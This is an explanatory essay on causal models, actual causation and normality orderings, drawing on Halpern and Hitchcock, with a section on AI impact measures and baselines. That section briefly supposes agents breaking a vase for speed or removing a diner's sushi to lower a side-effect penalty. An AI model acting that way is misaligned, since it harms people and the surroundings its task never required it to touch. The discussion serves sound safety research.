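# Separating a value-free causal model from explicitly stated normality parameters

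## Causal models, causal judgements and impact measures

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable would respond if something outside the system set the others. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use such models to work out what produced an outcome and what would have prevented it. People's judgements about causes depend both on what would have happened otherwise and on what they regard as normal, permitted or expected. Most people attribute a fire to a dropped match rather than to the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both.

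One approach is to keep the causal model factual and state the normative part separately, as parameters that others can read and dispute. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock worked out this division in detail for judgements about causes. A related problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where designers try to measure how much a system disturbs the world beyond what its task requires.

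### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain causal models with a forest fire. Three variables describe the situation, and each takes the value 1 or 0. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation for the fire is

F = max(L, M),

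since the larger of the two numbers is 1 whenever at least one of them is. If the wood is so wet that it takes lightning and a match together, the equation is

F = min(L, M).

The version with max is the disjunctive model and the version with min is the conjunctive model.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side fixes the left-hand side, not the reverse, so if the forest catches fire in some other way, nothing follows about lightning or matches. L and M also need values, but the modeller may not want to model the weather or the arsonist's psychology, so a further variable U represents the outside factors that determine them. The value of U is a pair (i, j), which sets L = i and M = j. Variables like U, whose values come from outside the model, are called exogenous, and L, M and F are endogenous.

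An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match, so the forest burned. If someone had caught the arsonist's hand in time, M = 0 would replace the equation M = j. In the disjunctive model, F = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest would still burn. In the conjunctive model, F = min(1, 0) = 0, so there would be no fire.

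| Intervention (lightning struck, arsonist dropped match) | F = max(L, M) | F = min(L, M) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set M to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set L to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree about everything that happened and differ only about what would have happened otherwise. Someone could not choose between them by watching this fire, but could by holding a match to a sample of the same wet wood. For this reason, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, regard the equations as objective, because once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them are correct. They call the choice of variables subjective, and it limits which causes a model can identify, since a model without a variable for unattended campfires can never return a campfire as the cause.

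The equations also depend on background conditions that they leave out. F = max(L, M) means that a dropped match would have started a fire under the conditions on the day (dry wood, enough undergrowth, oxygen in the air), not that a dropped match always starts one.

### Structure, actual causes and selection

The equations describe causal structure, meaning what would happen under each possible intervention. They do not specify what caused this particular fire, since the equation F = max(L, M) also holds in a forest that never burned. The causal relation between a particular event and a particular outcome is called actual causation, and it depends on what in fact happened.

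The most familiar test for actual causation is the but-for test of tort law: an act caused an injury if, but for the act, the injury would not have occurred. In the conjunctive model, the lightning and the match both pass. In the disjunctive model, the test fails when both events occur. Either one would have burned the forest without the other, so neither passes and the fire seems to have no cause. In 2005, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition on which it is enough that the outcome depends on the candidate under some suitable contingency. The fire depends on the lightning when the match is held at 0, and on the match when the lightning is held at 0, so both are actual causes. But the allowed contingencies must be limited. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's throw must not count as a cause merely because it would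 have broken the bottle without hers.

Neither structure nor actual causation yet explains why people leave oxygen out when they say what caused a fire. We can add oxygen to the model as a variable O, with F = min(O, max(L, M)). When lightning, match and oxygen are all present, removing the oxygen prevents the fire, but removing the match does not. By the but-for test, oxygen is a better candidate for the cause than the match, yet no fire investigator would put oxygen in the report. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for this habit of naming some of the factors behind an outcome and leaving out the rest.

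Normality seems to drive the causal judgement in this case. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré, whom Halpern and Hitchcock cite, observed that it makes sense to say oxygen caused a fire only if there was some reason to find its presence abnormal. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, retell a similar thought experiment. Forest rangers on Earth and scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is rare, look into the same fire. The rangers name the lightning as the cause and the Venusians, supposedly, name the oxygen, though they agree about what would have happened without either. Oxygen may be an extreme case, though. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, points to experiments by Cheng and Novick in which people did not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it was always present, and he prefers dry leaves as an example.

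One long tradition holds that a theory of causation should not single out some of an event's conditions as its causes. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, people say the cause was his foot slipping and leave out his weight, which was just as necessary. Mill thought this choice capricious because speakers pick whichever condition is most conspicuous or best suits their purpose. He concluded that the distinction between a cause and a mere condition has no scientific basis. David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination" and wanted only to know what it is for something to be one of the causes. Bebb and Beebee call this non-selective notion egalitarian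 and give reasons for wanting it. A court may need to establish which harms followed from a defendant's negligence before it asks whether the defendant is culpable. Someone who judges acts by their consequences needs a neutral way to identify those consequences.

Woodward agrees that some causal judgements do not involve selection, but he denies that selection is capricious, and experiments support him. When an outcome needs two factors together, as in F = min(L, M), people give the abnormal factor the higher causal rating. When either factor is enough, as in F = max(L, M), they give the more normal one the higher rating. Since the preference changes with the causal structure, it does not seem capricious. It may well be useful, for instance for identifying the best factor to intervene on.

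Norms do not appear to affect every causal judgement. In a forthcoming study of simulated collisions that Woodward reports, Cheng and colleagues varied how often each kind of cause occurred. When one cause pre-empted another, as Suzy's rock pre-empts Billy's, people gave the pre-empting cause the highest possible rating and the other cause zero, whatever the frequencies. The evidence is thin so far, but separating facts from norms is easier to defend if some causal judgements stay the same when normality changes.

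### "Value-free", "value-laden" and four senses of "normal"

"Value" here has its ethical sense and does not refer to the numbers that variables take. A causal model is value-free if the correctness of its equations does not depend on anyone's view of what is good, permitted or proper. Two people who disagree about whether arson is wrong will still have to accept the same result when they hold a match to the same wood. A value-free model may still be wrong, or its user may be unsure of it, as people were once unsure whether smoking causes cancer.

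A causal claim is value-laden if a change in the norms alone could change the verdict. The best-known demonstration is a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser, which Bebb and Beebee describe. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and faculty members are not, though in practice both do. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Eighteen undergraduates read the story. On average, they agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. Yet the shortage depended on both of them in the same way. Many later studies have found the same effect with other stories and a much wider range of participants. Bebb and Beebee add that if the rule had been reversed, everyone would presumably have named the assistant, even with much the same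 events.

It is less clear what the result shows about the concept of causation. Some psychologists think that a wish to blame the professor distorts people's causal judgement. Others think that participants take the question to be about who is accountable, and still others that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause". Halpern and Hitchcock don't choose between these explanations, but they accept that actual causation is value-laden. They expect objections, including that norms will make causation subjective, socially constructed and vague, and reply that we should look for objectivity in the causal structure rather than in actual causation.

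"Normal" is itself ambiguous, and at least four of its senses matter here:

- Frequent: what happens most of the time, or close to the average.
- Permitted: what morality or the law allows.
- Agreed by policy: what an institution has laid down for itself, such as a company's rule that staff who stay at home must bring a doctor's note.
- Functioning properly: what a heart or a car engine does when it works as it should. A faulty engine does no moral wrong, but it still falls short of a standard.

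Something can easily be normal in one of these senses but not in another. Faculty members in the pen story habitually take pens, so frequency gives no obvious reason to single out the professor, but the department's policy does. A majority can also break a law. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people still shift from one sense to another, because each is often a rough guide to the others, and that this can do harm. For example, schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, treating what most people do as what everyone ought to do.

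Frequency depends on a reference class, even though it looks like the safest of the four senses of "normal" because it is a matter of counting. Bebb and Beebee imagine a woman who eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten but has gone to a café today because someone invited her. Her absence is unusual for a weekday but entirely usual for a day on which she has accepted an invitation. Readers therefore learn little from a parameter labelled "normal" until its author states which sense is meant and, for frequency, the reference class.

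### Measuring the impact of an AI system

An impact measure is a penalty on an AI system for changing the world in ways that its task did not call for. Designers need one because they can rarely write down everything that matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent (a program that learns to act so as to collect reward) that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward depends only on speed, so the agent has an incentive to walk through the vase. The designer could add a rule about vases, but would then need rules about everything else that can break, and such a list is unlikely to keep up with complex environments. An impact measure instead penalises disruption in general. It cannot forbid all irreversible change, because an agent making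 an omelette has to break eggs. The penalty has to outweigh the reward for saving a few seconds by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

The problem has since arisen in agents built on language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether these agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions do not mention the harm.

Every such penalty measures change from a comparison point, which the literature calls a baseline. One obvious candidate is the starting state of the world, but this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. If a diner is about to eat a plate of sushi, for example, the agent could reduce its penalty by taking the plate away from him. Another candidate is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. This is the same kind of counterfactual as the one about the arsonist's hand. An intervention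 sets the agent's action to "none", and then the rest of the model runs.

Doing nothing is not always a neutral comparison, however. Bebb and Beebee discuss Jack, who promises to water his neighbour's plant but forgets, so the plant dies. Jack has had no impact compared with a world in which he does nothing, but he has killed the plant compared with one in which he keeps his promise. The causal model supplies both comparisons, but its equations do not determine which to use.

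Recent proposals state their comparison points explicitly. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count an outcome as detrimental if people get less value than they would if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental by this standard but not catastrophic, so they add a second, much lower reference point to express how bad an outcome is. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an action has a side effect if, compared with a null action, it alters certain parts of the world in a way that the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse. A contract lists the parts that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments. Whether an action would alter a ledger is a factual question, but whoever drew up the contract decided that ledgers count.

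The design deliberately separates these two kinds of ingredient. A causal layer holds the variables and equations, which anyone with the means to intervene can test. A normality layer holds the norms, the defaults and the judgements about what is relevant, each as a declared parameter. A declared parameter is a normative choice that its author has written down where others can read, test and dispute it. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory of causation, the normality layer is a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. In an impact measure, it would contain the baseline and the list of things that count. In the pen story, the causal layer includes the fact that the desk would not have run out if either person had left a pen behind, and the normality layer includes the rule that faculty members buy their own pens. A reader who thinks the rule is unfair can change that one entry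 and see whether the verdict on Professor Smith changes, without disputing where the pens went.

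## Halpern and Hitchcock's two layers: equations and a normality ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock formalize the two layers in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They start with a test for actual causes that uses only the equations, then add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. The test uses the ranking at only one point, so a reader can work out by hand how the norms affect a verdict.

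### The extended causal model

A causal model is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and their possible values, and F contains one equation for each endogenous variable. A context u assigns a value to each exogenous variable, such as (1, 1) for a day on which lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match. Halpern and Hitchcock consider only models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through others. In such a model, the context and the equations determine exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

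A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables. (The printed definition says "exogenous", which must be a slip, since every example lists endogenous ones.) A world does not have to obey the equations. For example, "match dropped, no lightning, no fire" is a world even in the disjunctive model, where a dropped match alone is enough to start a fire. The actual world, s(u), is the one that results in context u if nobody intervenes.

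An extended causal model is a triple (S, F, ⪰), where ⪰ is the normality ordering. The expression s ⪰ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t. The ordering is a partial preorder, meaning that every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ v, then s ⪰ v. If s ⪰ t but not t ⪰ s, then s is strictly more normal, written s ≻ t. If both hold, the worlds tie, written s ≡ t. If neither holds, the worlds are incomparable, and whoever supplied the ordering is unwilling to call either one more normal or the two equally normal. This may be sensible when one world contains an illegal act and the other a freak storm.

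Halpern and Hitchcock base the ordering on judgements about single variables, and they reserve the word "typical" for these judgements. World s is more normal than t if at least one variable takes a more typical value in s and none takes a more typical value in t. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. By default, it is also typical for variables to follow the equations. These are rules of thumb. A companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), develops a compact way to write the ordering down.

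In theories by Huber and Menzies, normality helps determine which counterfactuals are true. Halpern and Hitchcock use only the equations for this. They call this a "division of labor", in which the equations represent patterns of dependence that someone could test by intervening, and the ordering represents the normative and contextual factors that also influence causal judgements. Reordering the worlds may therefore change what counts as a cause of the fire, but not whether the forest would have burned without the match.

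### The Halpern-Pearl test

Halpern and Hitchcock build on the test for actual causation that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005. They do not argue that it is better than its rivals, and they expect their additions to work with other definitions of a similar form. Under this test, a candidate cause X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in context u if it meets three conditions.

1. X = x and φ both hold in the actual world.
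2. The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, such that for some other value x′ of X and some setting w of W:
   - (a) if an intervention sets X to x′ and W to w, φ is false;
   - (b) if X keeps its actual value x, φ stays true, whichever members of W an intervention sets to w and whichever members of Z it holds at their actual values.
3. No part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2 by itself.

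Condition 3 excludes irrelevant details, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause of the fire. In condition 2, the main part of the definition, the variables in Z make up the causal path from X to the outcome, and those in W are off that path. Step 2(a) applies the but-for test in an altered situation, and step 2(b) limits the alterations.

The disjunctive forest fire is a simple case, with F = max(L, M) and L = M = 1. To show that the lightning is a cause, we put M in W and set it to 0. Without lightning, F = max(0, 0) = 0, so step 2(a) holds. With lightning, F = 1 whether M is 0 or 1, so step 2(b) holds. The match is also a cause, by the same argument.

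Step 2(b) matters more when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup is ready to do so if he does not. Let A = 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, R = 1 if the backup is ready, B = 1 if the backup poisons it, and D = 1 if the victim dies. The equations are

B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B).

The actual values are A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. The assassin's act fails the ordinary but-for test, since without him the backup would have acted. It passes Halpern and Hitchcock's test because setting A to 0 while holding B at its actual value of 0 gives D = 0. The backup's readiness fails their test, which fits the fact that the backup never put any poison in the drink. The death depends on R only if an intervention sets A to 0, and step 2(b) then requires the victim to die even with B held at its actual value of 0. But in that case D = max(0, 0) = 0, so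 the victim lives.

Halpern later proposed a modified definition in which the variables in W must keep their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version in an example about loans. Changing an applicant's gender also changes the result of an intermediate check, and the decision stays the same. If the check is held at its actual result, changing gender flips the decision, so gender is an actual cause of the decision.

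### The normality clause and the grading of causes

The normality clause belongs to step 2(a). Setting X to x′ and W to w produces a particular world, the witness, which lacks both the candidate cause and the outcome. The clause requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world:

s(X = x′, W = w, u) ⪰ s(u).

The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to undo something exceptional rather than something routine. In the match example, the witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no match, which is ordinary. The witness for oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is far less normal than what happened, so the clause excludes oxygen as a cause. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the ordering would be different and oxygen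 could count as a cause.

The clause requires a witness at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, considered requiring a strictly more normal witness but rejected this because of cases like elections. Suppose a candidate wins by six votes to five. The victory depends on each of the six votes, but if all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal than the actual world, so under the stricter requirement nobody's vote would be a cause of the victory.

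A candidate cause may have several witnesses, and a witness is best if none of the others is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by comparing their best witnesses. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal than those of other candidates. On this account, when people speak of "the" cause, they mean the one with the highest grade.

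Grading also explains why causation seems to fade along a chain of events. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with a story that they attach to Regina v. Faulkner, although the real Irish case was a criminal one about the burning of a ship. In their version, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's loses heavily, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. His widow sues, and the court rules that lighting the match was not a cause of his death in the legal sense. Halpern and Hitchcock treat five conditions in the actual world as atypical: the match, the rum beside it, the other flammable material, the Lloyd's policy and the executive's mental instability. The witness for the match removes the match but must keep the other four, because the suicide would not depend on the match if any of them were missing. The best witness for the insurer's loss keeps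 only the executive's instability, so the loss gets a much higher grade as a cause than the match. The theory therefore agrees with the court in giving the match less standing, but it still counts the match as a cause to some degree, because the match's witness is more normal than the actual world.

Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, a book of 2016, kept extended causal models and grading and added an alternative way to incorporate normality.

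### The dying flowers

Philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can cause anything. Halpern and Hitchcock use a story about a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D = 1 if they die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W).

The flowers die only if it is hot and nobody waters them. In the actual world, H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. By the unamended Halpern-Pearl test, the hot weather and the missing water are both causes, because changing either one saves the flowers. Three worlds matter:

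| Name | (H, W, D) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | (1, 0, 1) | What happened |
| Cool | (0, 0, 0) | Witness for the hot weather |
| Watered | (1, 1, 0) | Witness for the neighbour's omission |

Beebee and the legal theorist Moore deny that omissions cause anything. Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes, Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status, and McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Each position corresponds to an ordering of the three worlds, while the equation stays the same:

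| View of omissions | Ordering | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Cool ≻ Actual ≻ Watered | No |
| Genuine causes | Cool ≡ Watered ⪰ Actual | Yes, as much as the weather |
| Secondary causes | Cool ≻ Watered ⪰ Actual | Yes, but less than the weather |
| Dependent on norms | Watered ⪰ Actual only if she had some obligation | Only if she had some obligation |

Someone who thinks that omissions are never causes always treats not acting as more normal than acting. This requires a clear line between acts and omissions, which is hard to draw. Halpern and Hitchcock ask, for example, whether an action hero who holds her breath to survive poison gas is doing something or merely not breathing. Someone who counts every omission as a cause has to accept that all the other neighbours also caused the flowers to die by not watering them. McGrath's view avoids this result,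 because a promise or a standing arrangement can make one neighbour's watering normal without affecting the rest.

The table simplifies one of these positions. Halpern and Hitchcock say that defenders of genuine omissions might only see a smaller gap between Cool and Watered than defenders of secondary omissions do. But a preorder doesn't represent the size of gaps, so the formal theory can separate the two views only if Cool and Watered tie on the genuine-omissions view. The table also represents each view without giving the grounds for it. Lewis wanted to keep principles for selecting among causes out of his theory, so he would hardly have described his own view as an opinion about what is normal. Still, the table shows where these philosophers disagree, since they can all agree that water would have saved the flowers.

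Halpern discusses a similar example set in a hospital. Billy is ill, and of the 100 doctors only doctor 1 has the job of treating him. Doctor 1 forgets, and nobody else treats Billy. Halpern gives each world a rank, with a higher number for a less normal world. A world has rank 1 if one doctor has the job and does it, rank 2 if that doctor has the job and nobody treats Billy, and rank 3 if some other doctor treats him. Doctor 1's omission is a cause because the world in which doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, which is more normal than the actual world's rank 2. Doctor 2's omission should not be a cause, since the world in which doctor 2 treats Billy instead has rank 3.

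This does not quite work, because step 2 also allows changes to the duty roster. If the roster is in W, it can be changed to give doctor 2 the job. The world in which doctor 2 has the job and does it has rank 1, and Billy stays ill under either roster as long as nobody treats him, so doctor 2's omission passes after all. Halpern's modified definition avoids this problem because it would hold the roster at its actual state. Whether the ordering succeeds can therefore depend on which version of the factual test it is used with.

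*AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing multi-agent AI systems, cites graded causation to support treating omissions as causes. It ties its variables for missing actions to duties, so the choice of variables already includes part of the norm.

### The needless antidote

The main argument for a second layer concerns pairs of stories that share the same equations but call for different causal verdicts. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. In their main example, which goes back to Hiddleston, an assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind about putting it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote to the coffee that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused him to survive, because there was no poison to neutralize.

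Let A = 1 if the assassin adds poison, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V = 1 if the victim survives. Then

V = max(1 − A, B).

This is the disjunctive forest fire with "no poison" in place of the lightning and "antidote" in place of the match. The victim survives if at least one holds, and in fact both do. In the forest, it seems right to count both the lightning and the match as causes. Any theory that uses only the equations must then also count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. The witness for this is the world with poison and no antidote, in which the victim dies.

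Halpern's 2008 paper and Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, offered a solution with numerical ranks. People typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, so a world gets a higher rank if it contains one of them and a higher rank still if it contains both:

| Poison (A) | Antidote (B) | Survives (V) | Rank | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
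| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Actual world |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Witness for the antidote |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

Both papers conclude that the antidote is not a cause because the witness is less normal than the actual world. This is wrong on the printed ranks, since the two worlds tie at 1 and the clause only requires the witness's rank to be no higher than the actual world's. The antidote therefore counts as a cause. Requiring a strictly more normal witness would exclude it, but would also bring back the problem with the six-to-five election. Another repair is to give the world with poison alone a rank of 2, on the grounds that poisoning someone is worse than protecting him. This works, but whoever assigns the ranks then has to defend that comparison.

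In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock drop numerical ranks and leave the two worlds incomparable. Compared with the actual world, the witness has a less typical value for the poison and a more typical one for the antidote. By their rule of thumb, neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the witness fails the clause and the antidote is not a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats the case the same way. The assassin's restraint has the same witness as the antidote, so it fails too, and nothing in the model caused the victim to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

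The verdict depends on what counts as typical. Some readers told Halpern and Hitchcock that assassins typically poison drinks. If so, the witness has the more typical value for both variables, and the antidote becomes a cause with a high grade. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. This defence is reasonable, but it requires choosing between senses of "normal", and the equations don't determine that choice.

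The antidote case also has a solution that needs no ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding a variable N for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, with N = A × B and V = max(1 − A, N). The structure now resembles that of the two assassins, and the antidote fails to count as a cause for the same reason as the backup's readiness. Survival depends on B only if A is 1, and step 2(b) then requires the victim to survive with N held at its actual value of 0, which he does not. They call this solution arguably preferable. This somewhat weakens the case for the normality layer, since at least one of the problems the layer was meant to solve seems to come from a causal model with too few variables.

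A staged rescue is a harder case. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One adds the antidote, and the other adds poison only after the antidote is in. The equation for V is the same as before, and A = B is added. The victim survives, and most people, though not all, deny that the antidote saved him, because adding it led to the poisoning. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, the antidote is a cause of his survival, with a witness in which there is poison but no antidote. If 0 is the typical value of both variables, this witness is even more normal than the actual world, since both include the poison but only the actual world includes the antidote.

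Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the second bodyguard's poisoning depends on the antidote, so the ordering should rank the ways it could depend. The most typical is never to add poison, the next is to add it only after the antidote, and the least typical is to add it regardless. The witness is then more typical than the actual world in regard to the antidote but less typical in regard to the second bodyguard's conduct, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote does not count as a cause. The distinction between a deceitful bodyguard and a murderous one is sensible, but it departs from their own default that following the equations is typical, and they introduce it because the simpler ordering gives the wrong answer. They show that adding a variable for the bodyguard's intentions would restore the default. They conjecture that such variables can always be constructed, though nothing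 guarantees that they correspond to anything real. In the earlier paper, they had conceded that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by making the actual world more normal than every witness.

### The pen experiment

Knobe and Fraser's participants rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the administrative assistant did. Nobody had to choose between them. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose later repeated the experiment and added a version in which the professor was also allowed to take pens. Halpern and Hitchcock report these average ratings:

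| Experiment | Scale | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser | −3 to +3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor allowed pens | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 3.53 |

Adding 4 to Knobe and Fraser's figures converts them to the replication's scale, giving 6.2 and 2.8. The gap between professor and assistant was 3.4 points in the original and 1.54 in the replication, less than half as large but still statistically significant. The professor's rating of 4.05 in the replication was barely above the midpoint of 4, so participants were roughly neutral on whether he had caused the problem, while they tended to deny that the assistant had.

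In the model, P = 1 if the professor takes a pen, A = 1 if the assistant does, and N = 1 if the receptionist has none left when she needs one, so N = min(P, A). Both acts count as causes of N = 1 under the Halpern-Pearl definition. The witness for the professor's act is a world in which only the assistant takes a pen, which complies with the policy, while the witness for the assistant's act is a world in which only the professor takes one, which violates it. The professor's witness is more normal, so his act gets the higher grade as a cause.

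Halpern and Hitchcock claim only this difference in grade. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) applies their theory more strictly and ranks the actual world between the two witnesses in normality, so the assistant is not a cause at all. That is correct if taking pens is typical for an assistant, as in the story. If taking a pen and leaving it are equally normal for an assistant, the assistant's witness is as normal as the actual world, and the assistant remains a minor cause.

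The version with the relaxed rule provides the best evidence for grading. The assistant's conduct did not change, but the assistant's rating rose by about a point and the professor's fell by about the same amount. People seem to judge a candidate cause partly by comparing it with its rivals, as the theory predicts.

Grading works less well when either factor would have been enough. Suppose that a single missing pen would have left the receptionist without one, so that N = max(P, A). The professor and the assistant now share the same witness, the world in which neither takes a pen, so their grades must be equal whatever the policy. But in the experiments that Woodward surveys, people favour the more normal factor in such cases. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reaches the same pattern from a theory about what a helpful speaker would say. The speaker should name the rarer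 factor when both are needed and the more common one when either is enough. The witness-based ranking captures this pattern only when both factors are needed.

People must also be able to apply the norms before they judge what caused what. The receptionist can tell that Professor Smith broke a policy about pens without knowing whether he caused the shortage. But nobody could tell whether he had broken a rule such as "don't cause problems" without first settling the causal question, so including such a rule in the normality layer would mean the two layers were no longer separate.

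In a legal example, one person's causal standing depends on another person's motives. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. According to Hart and Honoré, the law treats Anne's act as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as more typical than negligence, and negligence as more typical than malice. If Bob was careless, the witness without Anne's negligence is the more normal one, so she gets the higher grade. If he was malicious, the witness without his malice is more normal, so he gets the higher grade. Halpern and Hitchcock normally avoid comparing the typicality of different variables, but here the law ranks guilty states of mind. As with the ship's fire, the theory only lowers the grade of something the law does not count as a cause. Anne remains a cause when Bob is malicious because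 a world without her negligence is still more normal than the actual one.

### Where the theory locates objectivity

Halpern and Hitchcock say the equations are objective only after someone has chosen a suitable set of variables, and they don't claim that the normality ordering is objective. Actual causation depends on both the equations and the ordering, so they call it "the wrong place to look for objectivity".

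They do not think that this makes the ordering arbitrary. A lawyer arguing about whether a defendant caused some harm must justify her assumptions about what was normal, and her opponent can challenge them. They also do not insist on moral norms. A philosopher who wants no values in causation can use either a system's starting state or the way it would develop if left undisturbed as the default. Designers of AI impact measures choose between much the same two options when they pick a baseline.

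Lewis also accepted an objective structure of dependence and a further, practical choice of which causes to mention. Halpern and Hitchcock say they differ from this standard view only in grouping actual causation with the practical factors, whereas Lewis grouped it with the objective structure. They do so because the considerations that pick out the match over the oxygen as a cause also distinguish stories with identical equations. The strength of this argument depends on how many such stories are left once modellers have added every variable that belongs in the models, and adding the variable for neutralized poison removes at least one.

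Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes actual causation as an overlay on a skeleton of causal structure. He compares actual causation with justice, a concept that may be partly subjective and impossible to define precisely. People use the verb "cause" both for a specialized judgement about responsibility and for dependence in general, which hides the difference between them. In his view, the overlay can be partly subjective without casting doubt on the structure beneath it, which researchers can still investigate by experiment.

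The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of *Actual Causality* offers a good counterexample from engineering to any suggestion that actual causation is always a matter of opinion. When a machine of known design produces the wrong output, there is a fact of the matter about which component failures caused it and which repairs would fix the machine. But the output is wrong, and a component has failed, only by the standard of the design. The engineers agree on that standard before they open the machine, so they have no reason to argue about the normality ordering. The homeowner and her neighbour may have no comparable document to consult.

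## How a normality ordering is written down

To write down what was normal in the case of the dead flowers, the homeowner and her neighbour would have to state which possible situations, or worlds, are more normal than which others. Their story has three yes-or-no variables, so there are eight worlds and 28 pairs to compare, which is manageable. But each further variable doubles the number of worlds, so n variables give 2ⁿ worlds.

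*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, by Halpern and Hitchcock, estimates how much information a doctor would have to store to model a patient's bad headaches. The doctor considers only five variables: headache, stress, constricted blood vessels in the brain, aspirin and a blow to the head. These give 32 worlds, which can be put in strict order in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, before allowing for ties or unranked pairs. Storing one set of equations and one ordering takes close to 200 bits. With 50 variables there are more than 10¹⁵ worlds. Halpern and Hitchcock raise this as a psychological problem, since nobody could hold such an ordering in their head. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to publish an ordering for others to dispute, because the list would be too long to read.

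### Ranks and partial orderings

The simplest notation gives every world a number. Halpern takes his ranks from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions. They run from 0, for the most normal worlds, up to infinity. With ranks, "if p, then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds in which p holds. A ranking function compares every pair of worlds, whereas a partial preorder can leave some pairs uncompared. The example of the hospital with 100 doctors shows how much this difference matters.

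Let Aᵢ = 1 if doctor i is assigned to treat Billy, and Tᵢ = 1 if doctor i treats him. These 200 variables alone have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but Halpern and Hitchcock get the ranks they need from three statements: typically, no doctor is assigned to a given patient; a doctor who is not assigned to Billy typically does not treat him; and a doctor who is assigned to him typically does.

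| World | Number of such worlds | What is atypical | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is assigned, nobody treats Billy | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 100 | The assignment | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned, nobody treats him | 100 | The assignment and the neglect | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned, a different one treats him | 9,900 | The assignment, the neglect and the other doctor's treatment | 3 |

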